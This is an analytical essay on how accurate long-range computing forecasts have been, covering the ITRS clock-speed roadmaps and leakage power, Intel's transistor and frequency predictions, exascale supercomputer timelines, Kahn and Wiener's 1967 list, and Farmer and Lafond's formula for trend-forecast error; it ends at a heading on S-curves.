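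Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to maintain speed. But a transistor still leaks a little current below its threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by roughly 60 to 100 millivolts increases the leakage tenfold. The lower end of that range comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so making the transistor smaller does not reduce it.

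The ITRS engineers wrote the total power as

P = αCV²f + I_off × V

where I_off is the leakage current. The second term does not depend on frequency, because the transistors leak whether or not they are doing anything. Lowering the voltage and the threshold together reduces the first term and, past some point, increases the second by more.

The clock frequencies in the 2001 table required transistors that would leak far more current. In the transistor figures that Kahng showed, the supply voltage of high-performance chips falls from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. The threshold voltage falls from 0.19 volts to 0.05 and then to 0.003, at which point the transistor is hardly ever off. Leakage for a given width of transistor rises 100-fold by 2007 and 1,000-fold by 2016. The rise to 2007 is tenfold for every 70-millivolt drop in threshold, close to the best that physics allows,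 so the engineers had calculated the leakage correctly, and they published it in the same edition as the clock frequencies.

By 2007 the plan for lower voltages had failed. The ITRS tables of that year give a supply voltage of 1.1 volts for 2007 and 0.8 volts for 2016. At those voltages, each switching event would use 2.5 times as much energy in 2007 as under the 2001 plan, and four times as much in 2016, for the same capacitance.

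The usual remedy was to put several processor cores on one chip. The ITRS engineers pointed out in 2001 that two cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage use a quarter of the power that one core needs to do the same work. The saving comes entirely from the lower voltage. At the same voltage, two cores at half the frequency use as much power as one at full frequency. Multiple cores also help only when programmers can divide the work between them. A program that has to run as a single sequence of steps gained far less from the extra transistors than it had from a faster clock.

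### Intel's forecast of 30 GHz

Intel's engineers had drawn attention to the heat problem before clock speeds stopped rising. In 1999 Fred Pollack, the director of Intel's microprocessor research laboratories, showed a chart of the power that successive processors gave off per unit of area. For comparison he marked the levels of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. The chart became famous among chip designers. Its extrapolation was useful because the later points were so absurdly high that designers could see the trend had to break.

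In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast 30 GHz processors with 10 billion transistors by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering explains this as a natural reading of the trend, since clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s. It calculates that the same rate would have given about 10 GHz in 2010. That figure can't be right, because doubling every 18 months from 2 GHz in 2001 gives 128 GHz in 2010.

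Young's figures fit Gelsinger's forecast much better. Frequency rose from 100 MHz in 1991 to 2.0 GHz in 2001, a factor of 20 in ten years. Another nine years at the same rate gives 29.6 GHz in 2010, close to Gelsinger's 30 GHz, though he may have had other reasons for choosing that number. His forecast was about 2.6 times the 11.5 GHz that the ITRS gave for the same year. Both forecasts assumed that transistors would keep getting faster. For Gelsinger's to come true, either the stages also had to keep getting shorter, which the ITRS had already ruled out, or the transistors had to improve much faster than the ITRS expected.

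The slowdown was already visible in Young's last interval. Frequency grew by about 50% a year from 1997 to 2001 and by about 17% a year from 2001 to 2005. An analyst in 2005 who fitted a single line to all the data since 1991 would have missed it, because that line still gives growth of about 30% a year.

### Was the failure foreseeable?

The physics was known from the start. In the 1974 paper that gave the scaling rules, Dennard and his colleagues wrote that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold does not scale as they would like, and warned that this would matter for memory chips that need low leakage. In a 1995 paper with guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004, Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi discussed why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and expected the problem to stay manageable until then. Clock frequencies stalled at about that time, but 2004 was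 only the end of the period their guidelines covered, not a prediction of when the stall would come.

The 2001 roadmap also warned that processors would exceed the power limits of their packages, by more than 20-fold according to its System Drivers chapter. In his 2002 lecture, Kahng described speed and power as knobs that were "running out" and said not to expect frequency to keep doubling with each generation. A careful reader of the whole roadmap could have seen that processors were unlikely to reach the frequencies in its table.

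The 2003 edition of the ITRS gave a much milder warning, projecting that processors would exceed the limit by a factor of nearly 4. Most of that improvement could have come from a more generous assumption about cooling. The 2001 edition had estimated that affordable packages with forced-air cooling would be able to remove 50 watts per square centimetre by the end of the roadmap, and the 2003 edition put the packaging limit at 200. That change alone would reduce a 20-fold excess to a fivefold one. In the 2007 tables the limit was back down to 64 watts per square centimetre for server chips and at most 108 for desktop chips. The 2003 edition also listed heat among the reasons designers would avoid very deep pipelines, but the same paragraph lowered the floor on n, which allowed deeper ones.

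In July 2005, when Intel's 3.8 GHz chip was already eight months old, ITRS committee member Bob Doering of Texas Instruments called the next edition "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several scaling parameters (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005). He did not name frequency.

Sebastian Nickel, a researcher who compared the editions, found this hard to understand. He wrote to people in the industry to ask whether the 2007 cuts showed that the earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or only that the industry had set ambitious targets and held on to them until it had to admit defeat. Most who replied explained the technical causes but did not address this question. Dennard did, but declined to judge between wishful thinking and hard facts, adding that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

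Dennard's remark is a fair defence of engineers who took on a hard problem. Leakage had a second cause, the thinning of the insulating layer under the gate, which let electrons tunnel through. In 2002 Kahng expected high-performance chips to need a new insulator in 2007 or later, and Intel began selling chips with one in 2007. Engineers could not have known in 2001 which problems would be solved this way. But leakage below the threshold was different, because no change of material removes the thermal limit on how sharply an ordinary transistor turns off. The roadmap depended on a new kind of switch or much less switching, and it gave no date for either.

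The best explanation for the optimistic tables is that they partly served to set requirements for transistor designers. The 2001 chapter acknowledges that people had read past frequency trends as requirements for future transistors, and that these requirements led to the very thin insulators and high leakage in the roadmap. The transistor group used the frequency line to determine how fast its devices had to be, and the speed of the planned devices was then used to justify the frequency line. This circular process did not take power into account until 2007.

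The design group's 2007 figure of 8% clock-speed growth was still partly a target. The group kept that growth so as not to stall research, and it fitted the power limit only if the share of a chip switching in each cycle fell by 5% every year, a reduction Kahng himself called "magic".

This explains the tables but does not make them good forecasts. The strongest evidence against them is the entry for 2005, which was 36% too high even though it was only four years ahead. For the later years, the engineers had done the calculation that would have corrected the frequencies, but they printed it as a separate warning about power.

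### Kurzweil's chart

People outside the industry could easily confuse targets with predictions. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil charted microprocessor clock speeds in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, attributes the points for 1976 to 1999 to a study of computer prices by three economists. The points for 2001 to 2016 come from the "on-chip local clock" row in the 2002 update of the ITRS.

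The note describes both sets as data, but the second set extended more than ten years past the book's publication. If the 2002 update kept the frequencies of the 2001 edition, the chart ended at almost 29 GHz. The smooth exponential growth in the last part of the chart came from the ITRS model's assumption that transistors would speed up by 17% a year, so those points were not independent evidence that the trend would continue.

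## How accurate were other forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

Clock frequency is the best-known failure in computer forecasting, but one failure is a poor guide to the rest. Comparing forecasts takes a common scale, because missing by a factor of two is a much bigger mistake over five years than over twenty. One way is to divide the outcome by the forecast and spread the ratio over the years in between:

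yearly error = (outcome / forecast)^(1/years) − 1

A positive result means that the quantity grew faster than the forecaster assumed.

In *Microprocessors circa 2000*, four Intel engineers (Gelsinger, Gargini and colleagues, 1989) projected that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors on a chip one inch square. Two of the four later gave the projected clock frequency as 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 of late 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. Its clock frequency was 1,500 / 250 = 6 times the forecast. Over the eleven-year horizon, frequency therefore grew about 18% a year faster than the engineers had assumed (6^(1/11) ≈ 1.177). The transistor count was 0.84 times the forecast, an error of −1.6% a year.

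Most of the other long-range forecasts also came from Intel. In 1989, Dave House, the source of the 18-month version of Moore's law, told conference audiences to expect a 100-million-transistor chip at the start of the new century, according to MicroDesign Resources (1997), the publisher of Microprocessor Report. Yu (1996), the head of Intel's microprocessor products, looked ten years ahead in *The Future of Microprocessors*. Intel's chief executive, Grove (1996), looked fifteen years ahead in *Keynote Transcript*. Gelsinger (2001) made a new forecast for 2010 in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*. The one forecaster from outside Intel, the technology journalist Peter Coffee (2006), used *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short* to grade projections from a talk he had given in 1995.

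| Forecaster, year | Target year | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Yearly error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 1975 | Components per chip | 65,000 | about half that | −7% |
| Gelsinger and colleagues, 1989 | 2000 | Transistors | 50 million | 42 million | −2% |
| Gelsinger and colleagues, 1989 | 2000 | Clock frequency | 250 MHz | 1.5 GHz | +18% |
| House, 1989 | 2000 | Transistors | 100 million | 42 million | −8% |
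| Coffee, 1995 | 2005 | Clock frequency | 870 MHz | 2 GHz (2006) | +8% |
| Coffee, 1995 | 2005 | Home data rate | 610 kbit/s | 2.4 Mbit/s (2006) | +13% |
| Yu, 1996 | 2006 | Clock frequency | 4 GHz | 3.8 GHz (2005) | −1% |
| Grove, 1996 | 2011 | Transistors | 1 billion | 1.4 billion (2012) | 0 to +2% |
| Grove, 1996 | 2011 | Clock frequency | 10 GHz | 3.8 to 7.6 GHz | −6 to −2% |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | Clock frequency | 20 to 30 GHz | 3.8 to 7.6 GHz | −21 to −10% |

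For clock frequency in 2010 and 2011, the table gives the limits between which the fastest standard processors stayed.

### Transistor counts and clock frequencies

Sources disagree about how accurate Moore's first forecast was. Live Science's *What is Moore's Law* counts nine doublings in the ten years instead of ten, which would make the actual figure half the forecast. IT-Online, a news site, reports that a memory chip of 1975 had 65,536 transistors, almost exactly as predicted. That number seems to have been calculated from the law itself, because 65,536 is 2^16, the result of doubling every year from a single component in 1959. The chip that Moore plotted for 1975 was a memory with 16,384 bits, which would have needed four components per bit to reach 65,536.

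Grove's transistor forecast was very accurate for one made fifteen years ahead. Live Science gives up to 1.4 billion transistors for Intel's Core processors of 2012, and subtracting a year's growth gives about 1 billion for 2011. But Grove expected a chip measuring 1.8 inches on each side, or about 2,090 mm², roughly four times the size of the large server chips that Kahng described in 2013. Even on a chip as large as those server chips, 1.4 billion transistors would be more than five times as densely packed as Grove expected. His transistor count was accurate because his overestimate of the area offset his underestimate of the density.

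Yu's clock forecast was even closer, also partly by luck. He expected 900 MHz in 2000 and 4 GHz in 2006, and steady growth between those dates would have meant about 2.4 GHz in 2004. Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz chip by the end of that year. His forecast caught up with real chips in 2006 only because their clock speeds had stopped rising.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. Grove and Yu both checked the 1989 paper's predictions for 1996, when its clock forecast still looked quite good. The engineers had projected 150 MHz for that year and Intel had reached 200 MHz, an error of 4% a year. Over the next four years frequency rose 7.5-fold, but the engineers had projected less than a twofold rise. Gelsinger later attributed a factor of about 13 in the decade's frequency growth to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to cleverer processor design.

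By 2001 he knew that he and his co-authors had forecast frequencies that were far too low. He also showed that if the trends continued, processors would soon use too much power to be practical, and he wrote that "business as usual" would not work. Yet he ended the same paper by forecasting 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. He had corrected for his earlier mistake just before the trend turned, so his second forecast was too high by about as much as the first was too low.

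The 1989 performance forecast is harder to score because sources give different figures for it. The paper's abstract gives over 2,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) for several processors working together on one chip, but Gelsinger later cited 750 MIPS and Yu 700. In 1996 Yu expected Intel to reach 2,400 MIPS by 2000. Compared with that, the 1989 forecast was too low by a factor of 3.4 if it was 700 MIPS, but only 1.2 if it was 2,000. The plan to put several processors on one chip was premature. Yu explained that designers had instead found ways for a single processor to carry out more instructions at once.

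The industry's first roadmap, from 1993, also had a mixed record. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* (2016) lists its forecasts for 2007, which include chips drawing 200 watts and silicon wafers up to 400 mm across. The power forecast matches the limit that the ITRS adopted in 2007, but manufacturers were still using 300 mm wafers in 2016. Larger wafers depend on new machines throughout the factory, not on smaller transistors, so the trend in transistor counts gave no reason to expect them.

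### Coffee's missing years

Coffee concluded from his errors that people underestimate what ten years will bring, but his modem forecast may have been too low simply because he extended the trend to 2002 and dated the result 2005. Modem speeds had risen eightfold in five years, from 1,200 bits per second in 1987 to 9,600 in 1992. At that rate, they would reach about 614,000 bits per second in 2002 and 2.1 million in 2005. He projected 610,000 for 2005, and he actually had 2.4 million in 2006.

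His clock speed forecast has the same gap. He started from a 16 MHz chip of 1988 and a 66 MHz chip of 1993. That trend reaches 870 MHz, his forecast, in 2002. It reaches 2 GHz, the speed of the chip he found on sale in 2006, by 2005. His trends were good, but he stopped extending them about three years too early.

He also calculated that the price-performance of the 2006 chip was almost 12 times better than he had forecast, but his inputs imply that it was only 5.7 times the forecast. He had projected 42 times the speed of the 66 MHz chip for $790. The 2006 chip cost $320 and was about 97 times as fast, counting both of its cores and the roughly 60% more work each did per cycle than the old chip. A forecaster's published assessment of his own forecast can therefore be off by a factor of two even when he is frank about his mistakes.

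### The first exascale machine

Supercomputer forecasts usually predict when machines will reach a given speed, rather than how fast they will be in a given year. After IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine to pass one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) in 2008, people asked when another would reach one exaFLOP/s, a thousand times more. *Exascale Computing* (Borkar, 2013), a lecture by an Intel engineer, includes a chart that shows computing speed increasing a thousandfold in steps of 12, 11 and 10 years. A ten-year step from Roadrunner would put the first exaFLOP/s machine in 2018.

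The US defence research agency DARPA had asked about an earlier target date, 2015. In 2007 it commissioned a study group under the computer architect Peter Kogge to find out what would have to be developed to build an exaFLOP/s machine by then. Kogge wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that this allowed half the time the previous thousandfold step had taken. In his slides, Kogge (2009) put that step at more than 14 years, counting from the first workshop on petaFLOP/s machines in 1994.

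In 2008 the group concluded that current trends were "insufficient" to produce an exaFLOP/s machine within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. Power was the main obstacle. The group had asked whether the machine could run on 20 megawatts, but *Exascale Research* (2011), a white paper, reported that a trial design using the technology forecast for 2015 needed close to 70. The design also had little memory for its speed and would have run for only about 40 minutes between interruptions. Kogge later made a more detailed estimate of more than 400 megawatts.

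Other evidence from the time supports Kogge's higher figure. IBM's Sequoia, the fastest supercomputer of mid-2012, used 7.89 megawatts at its peak. At the same efficiency, a machine running at one exaFLOP/s would have used about 400 megawatts. By October 2015, the US Department of Energy was aiming for an exascale machine in "202X", according to R&D World's *Three Scenarios for the Evolution of Exascale Computing* (2015).

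Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.1 exaFLOP/s in May 2022. It was the first machine above one exaFLOP/s on the TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers, and it used about 21 megawatts. Dividing speed by power gives the efficiency that each design needed:

| Machine or design | Power (MW) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Kogge's detailed estimate | 400 | 2.5 |
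| Trial design of 2008 | 70 | 14 |
| Study group's power goal | 20 | 50 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 21 | 52 |

Frontier came seven years after DARPA's target and four years after the date extrapolated from the trend, but it only slightly exceeded the power budget. Between Sequoia and Frontier, energy efficiency rose about twentyfold in ten years, or 35% a year. A buyer willing to pay for several times as much electricity could probably have had an exaFLOP/s machine earlier. Extending the speed trend therefore also required an assumption, usually unstated, about how much power buyers would accept.

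The study group's conclusion was correct, because no exaFLOP/s machine appeared on the list by 2018. The trend was further off than a four-year delay suggests. A thousandfold increase in ten years requires doubling every year, but the increase took fourteen years, which is growth of 64% a year. Measured as in the first table, the error is −18% a year, as large as the errors in some of the worst clock forecasts.

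### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Intel's engineers and the supercomputer designers forecast numbers, while many futurists forecast only that something would exist. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade these forecasts.

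According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the experts independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that might still come true, and a 4 or 5 one that was wrong or looked absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

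By that standard, about 45% of the 100 forecasts were accurate. Albright also sorted them into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were accurate, while no other field did better than 50%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers", and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

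The threshold was strict enough that some forecasts most of the panel thought had come true could have counted as misses. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. The figure for computing is also based on few cases. A hundred forecasts in nine fields is about eleven per field, so changing one verdict would move a field's result by about nine percentage points.

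The larger difficulty is that the computing forecasts were easier to satisfy than the numerical ones. Businesses would probably have been using computers everywhere by 2000 whether computing power doubled every year or every three years, although over 33 years the first rate multiplies it by more than eight billion and the second by about 2,000. Albright asked whether Moore's law had made the field more predictable. It may have, but the 80% shows only that Kahn and Wiener picked the right direction. The economist John Kay thought they had still been too cautious about computing. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he judged that someone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

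Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected that share of the innovations to arrive. His best evidence is their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. On this reading, even their computing forecasts came true less often than they expected.

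### The record since 2017

More recent roadmaps have mostly been too optimistic about how far transistors and wires would shrink. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the engineers preparing the new IRDS expected the gate pitch to fall to 24 nm and stay there. They also expected smaller dimensions to stop cutting the cost of a chip in about 2024. In the imec roadmap that Tom's Hardware described, the gate pitch is still 42 nm in 2033. The engineers were right to expect a limit to shrinking, but the industry slowed down at about twice the gate pitch they forecast.

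The IRDS has also pushed back its later dates. It moved its projection for a half-pitch of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective by a blogger who had written about the limits of computing in late 2021. The date slipped by five years over a four-year period, so the target is now a year further away than it was at the start. The lithography chapter of IRDS (2020) had not included the finest wiring it projected for 2028 among the features with known manufacturing solutions, which made that target close to what the ITRS called a red brick.

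Chips may still improve faster than their wires shrink, even though the date for the 8 nm half-pitch has moved later. The roadmap's editors explain that manufacturers have found other ways to save space, such as moving the power supply lines to the back of the chip. The blogger leaves open whether the delay shows that shrinking has reached a plateau or that engineers keep finding easier improvements.

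The evidence from on-chip memory is less ambiguous. The memory cell in TSMC's N3E generation is the same size as the one in the earlier N5 generation. TSMC and Intel claim that their next generations will increase memory density by just under 20%. Under the old ITRS rule of doubling with each node, the two steps from N5 to "2 nm" would have quadrupled density. Samavedam, a researcher at imec, told Semiconductor Engineering's *Tech Forecast* that it no longer makes sense to build large on-chip memories in the most advanced generation. Designers had long used dense memory to raise their transistor counts, so this slowdown affects the number of transistors per chip, which Moore's law describes.

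The newest data on CPU transistor counts come from Jonathan Koomey, who studies the efficiency of computers. On 22 October 2026, he published a graph of the counts from 1975 to 2025 in *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) and wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The graph shows the geometric mean for each year's chips, a straight-line fit to the whole period, and a line that doubles every two years. His firm built the new processor database behind the graph with colleagues at MIT, who plan to release it officially in November 2026.

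Koomey used an average, while Moore's 1975 measure was the most complex chip on sale. An average can also fall behind because manufacturers sell more small, cheap processors. Evidence of slowing has to come from data for recent years falling below the fitted line.

A few well-known chips support his conclusion for CPUs. Doubling every two years from the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors gives 2.7 billion in 2012, about twice as many as Intel's Core processors had that year. Graphics chips kept up with that rate for longer. The same calculation gives 10.8 billion for 2016, when Nvidia's P100 had 15 billion, according to AnandTech. Koomey's graph omits graphics chips, although his database includes them.

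### Which forecasts people remember

All these scores depend on which forecasts survive. When Grove, Yu and Gelsinger looked back at Intel's 1989 predictions, they cited the engineers' paper, which predicted 50 million transistors. None of them mentioned that House, an Intel vice president, had predicted 100 million the same year. The paper's error was −2% a year and House's was −8%. A historian who relied on Intel's own retrospectives would miss the less accurate forecast.

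Forecasters who grade themselves can also be generous. In August 1997, Microprocessor Report reviewed ten years of its own predictions in *Fantastic Forecasts*, published by MicroDesign Resources. In 1993 it had forecast processors with 50 million transistors and gate lengths under 0.2 microns by the end of the decade. *Fantastic Forecasts* stated that the industry would meet the first goal in 1998 and the second in 1999, so it graded both forecasts before their outcomes were known. It also called a set of 1988 predictions "fairly accurate", although they included Motorola's 88000 becoming the leading high-end processor and eclipsing Sun's SPARC. By 1997 SPARC was the best-selling workstation processor of its kind.

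Ray Kurzweil, who charted the ITRS clock forecasts as data, counted 78% of one set of his predictions as entirely correct. *Futurist predictions*, an independent assessment by Luu, put his accuracy at 7%. The two assessments used different samples and standards, so Kurzweil's bias alone does not explain the gap. Choosing easy questions can also produce a high score. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash predictions.

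Mistaken pessimistic forecasts are also easy to overlook. In 1994 the magazine article *CPU Performance* predicted when and why microprocessors would fall below their historical rate of improvement. For another decade, clock frequencies grew faster than even Intel had expected. According to the last ITRS, someone had announced the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s. Its editors had an interest in saying so, but a scorecard of famous forecasts will include few of those announcements, which makes forecasters as a group look less pessimistic than they were.

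Forecasts are better evidence of accuracy when they are chosen by a rule, before anyone looks at how they turned out. Kahn and Wiener's list meets this standard better than the Intel forecasts do, because Albright's judges graded all 100 entries. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared a broad set of American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in a technology predicted its future no better than other people did.

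Stating a probability in advance also makes a forecast easier to grade fairly. In a comment on the 2021 essay about the limits of computing, a reader gave a 65% chance that AI chips would do about ten times more operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Four years later the essay's author, citing an estimate from the AI model Claude, put the gain so far at about 2.9-fold, on course for roughly eightfold by 2028. Chips' growing use of less precise arithmetic complicates that estimate, so scoring the forecast will require an agreed way of counting operations.

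## How large an error should a trend forecast carry?

The reader who gave a 65% chance to a tenfold gain by 2028 chose that number by judgement. A forecaster can also calculate an error range from the trend's past behaviour. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large an error to expect from a simple trend forecast. They tested it on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

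### A trend with accumulating shocks

The model follows the cost of one unit of a technology, such as one transistor, after inflation. Costs tend to fall by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount, so the model uses y_t, the natural logarithm of the cost in year t:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in y, which is negative when costs fall. Each year's shock n_t comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.50 and K at 0.24. In an average year the cost falls to e^−0.50, or 61%, of what it was, and a typical shock leaves it about 27% above or 21% below that.

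Many forecasters instead fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat each year's distance from the line as independent noise, so a bad year has no effect on later years. In a random walk, a shock shifts the cost in every later year, because each change starts from the current cost. If a shortage raises the cost by 30%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 30%.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the estimated drift, μ̂, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. The error then has two parts:

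error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

The second part is the sum of τ future shocks, each with variance K², so its variance is τK². The first part comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and uncertainty about the trend's true rate contribute equally to the forecast variance when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the rate contributes more. A 20-year forecast has a variance of 100K² if it rests on five yearly changes, but only 31K² if it rests on 37. With few data points K is uncertain too, which raises the expected squared error by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. That factor is 2 for five changes and 1.06 for 37.

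This formula assumes that one year's shock tells us nothing about the next. In practice good years tend to follow good years, so Farmer and Lafond let a share θ of each shock carry over into the following year. The variance becomes

K² × A\* / (1 + θ²), with A\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

Setting θ to zero gives the simpler formula. With the chosen value of 0.63, the variance of a long-range forecast based on a long record is nearly twice what that formula gives.

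### Testing the formula on past data

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hindcasts, forecasts that use only the data available at a past date. Of 66 technologies, they dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. For each of the others, they took six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record. Then they moved the six-year window forward by one year and repeated the forecasts. They made 8,212 forecasts this way, and their main test used the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead.

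These forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated many data sets that followed the model exactly, ran the same hindcasts on them, and compared the resulting errors with the real ones.

The actual squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m, but they were about twice as large as the formula predicted with θ = 0. With θ = 0.63, the predicted and actual sizes matched at almost every horizon, and the spread of the errors matched the predicted distribution. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

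They chose 0.63 to make the sizes match, so the match is not independent evidence for the model. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gave only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. The more impressive result is that one value worked across twenty horizons and so many different products.

The choice of technologies also helped the model. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that had not improved, judging by their full records, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM (the main memory of computers), hard disks and laser diodes. The formula's good average record is therefore weak evidence about whether it suits computing.

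### The cost of a transistor, 5 to 20 years ahead

The hindcasts used short windows to get as many tests as possible. Errors shrank as the windows grew from four to sixteen changes, so a real forecast should use the whole record. For transistors, the record covers 38 years, or 37 changes.

At a horizon of ten years, τ + τ²/m is 12.7 and A\* is 32.1, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √(32.1/1.397) = 1.15. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 2.25 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 9.5. The central forecast is a 148-fold fall, from e^(0.50 × 10). The last column of the table expresses the half-width of the range in years of average progress by dividing it by the drift.

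| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% range | Half-width in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.8-fold to 53-fold | 2.9 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 16-fold to 1,400-fold | 4.5 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 630-fold to 770,000-fold | 7.1 |

A forecaster could therefore be almost certain that transistors would get much cheaper within ten years, but not know whether the drop would be closer to twentyfold or a thousandfold. Expressed as time, that range is only about four and a half years either way.

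The width of the range depends on θ. In a later paper on solar panels, Lafond, Farmer and several colleagues used 0.23 instead of 0.63. With that value, the ten-year range for transistors would narrow from a factor of 9.5 either way to a factor of 7.2.

DRAM became cheaper almost as fast as transistors (μ = −0.45), but less steadily (K = 0.38). Its ten-year forecast is a 90-fold fall in price, with a 95% range from 2.5-fold to 3,200-fold. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* allows a rough check. Prices fell tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, which agrees with Farmer and Lafond's drift, but after 2010 the rate slowed to tenfold in about 14 years, or about fivefold in ten. A fivefold fall is within the 95% range, though the formula gives only about a 6% chance of a fall that small.

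In August 2026 TechSpot cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024, mainly because of demand from AI companies. A forecast from early 2024 with the same drift and volatility would have missed by more than three standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme shocks are more common than a normal distribution allows, and one shortage that made the news can't overturn a result from thousands of forecasts. But the shortage is a reason to distrust the formula's very small probabilities, especially for market prices, which can rise steeply even when production costs don't.

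### Does progress depend on time or on production?

A trend in time treats progress as something that happens every year regardless of what manufacturers do. The main alternative is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

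y_t − y_{t−1} = ω(x_t − x_{t−1}) + η_t

where η_t is a random shock and ω measures how strongly cost responds to production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.849 for transistors. Each doubling of the number ever made therefore cut the cost by 1 − 2^−0.849, or 44%.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two laws and several others in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. The trend in time was a close second, though the gap was somewhat larger at long horizons. They also tried a formula that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that they dropped it.

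The two laws performed alike because production usually grows exponentially. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if x rises by a constant r every year, Wright's law makes y change by ωr every year, which is a trend in time with μ = ωr. Estimates by Lafond and colleagues show how closely this relation holds for computer hardware. K and the corresponding figure for Wright's law give the size of the yearly shocks that each law leaves unexplained.

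| | Transistors | DRAM | Hard disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of cumulative production, r | 0.582 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| Response of cost to production, ω | −0.849 | −0.680 | −0.911 |
| Drift implied by Wright's law, ωr | −0.494 | −0.431 | −0.554 |
| Observed drift, μ | −0.498 | −0.446 | −0.593 |
| Unexplained shocks, trend in time (K) | 0.240 | 0.383 | 0.314 |
| Unexplained shocks, Wright's law | 0.226 | 0.380 | 0.364 |

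Using production figures reduces the unexplained shocks only slightly for transistors and hardly at all for DRAM, and Wright's law does worse for hard disks. Cumulative production includes all past years, so one bad year for sales barely changes its growth, and it works much like the date as a predictor. The Wright's law hindcasts also used the true production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict those too, which would add error.

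To tell the laws apart, researchers would need technologies whose production stopped growing at a steady rate, and Nagy and colleagues had too few. If cumulative production of transistors grew half as fast as before, for example, their cost would fall by about 22% a year under Wright's law but would keep falling by 39% under the trend in time.

Under Wright's law, governments and companies could speed up progress by producing more only if production causes the fall in cost. Lower costs also raise demand, and so production, and the correlation alone can't show which effect is stronger. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, predicting cost from time is simpler than predicting it from production, and nearly as accurate.

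### S-curves and the break in clock speed

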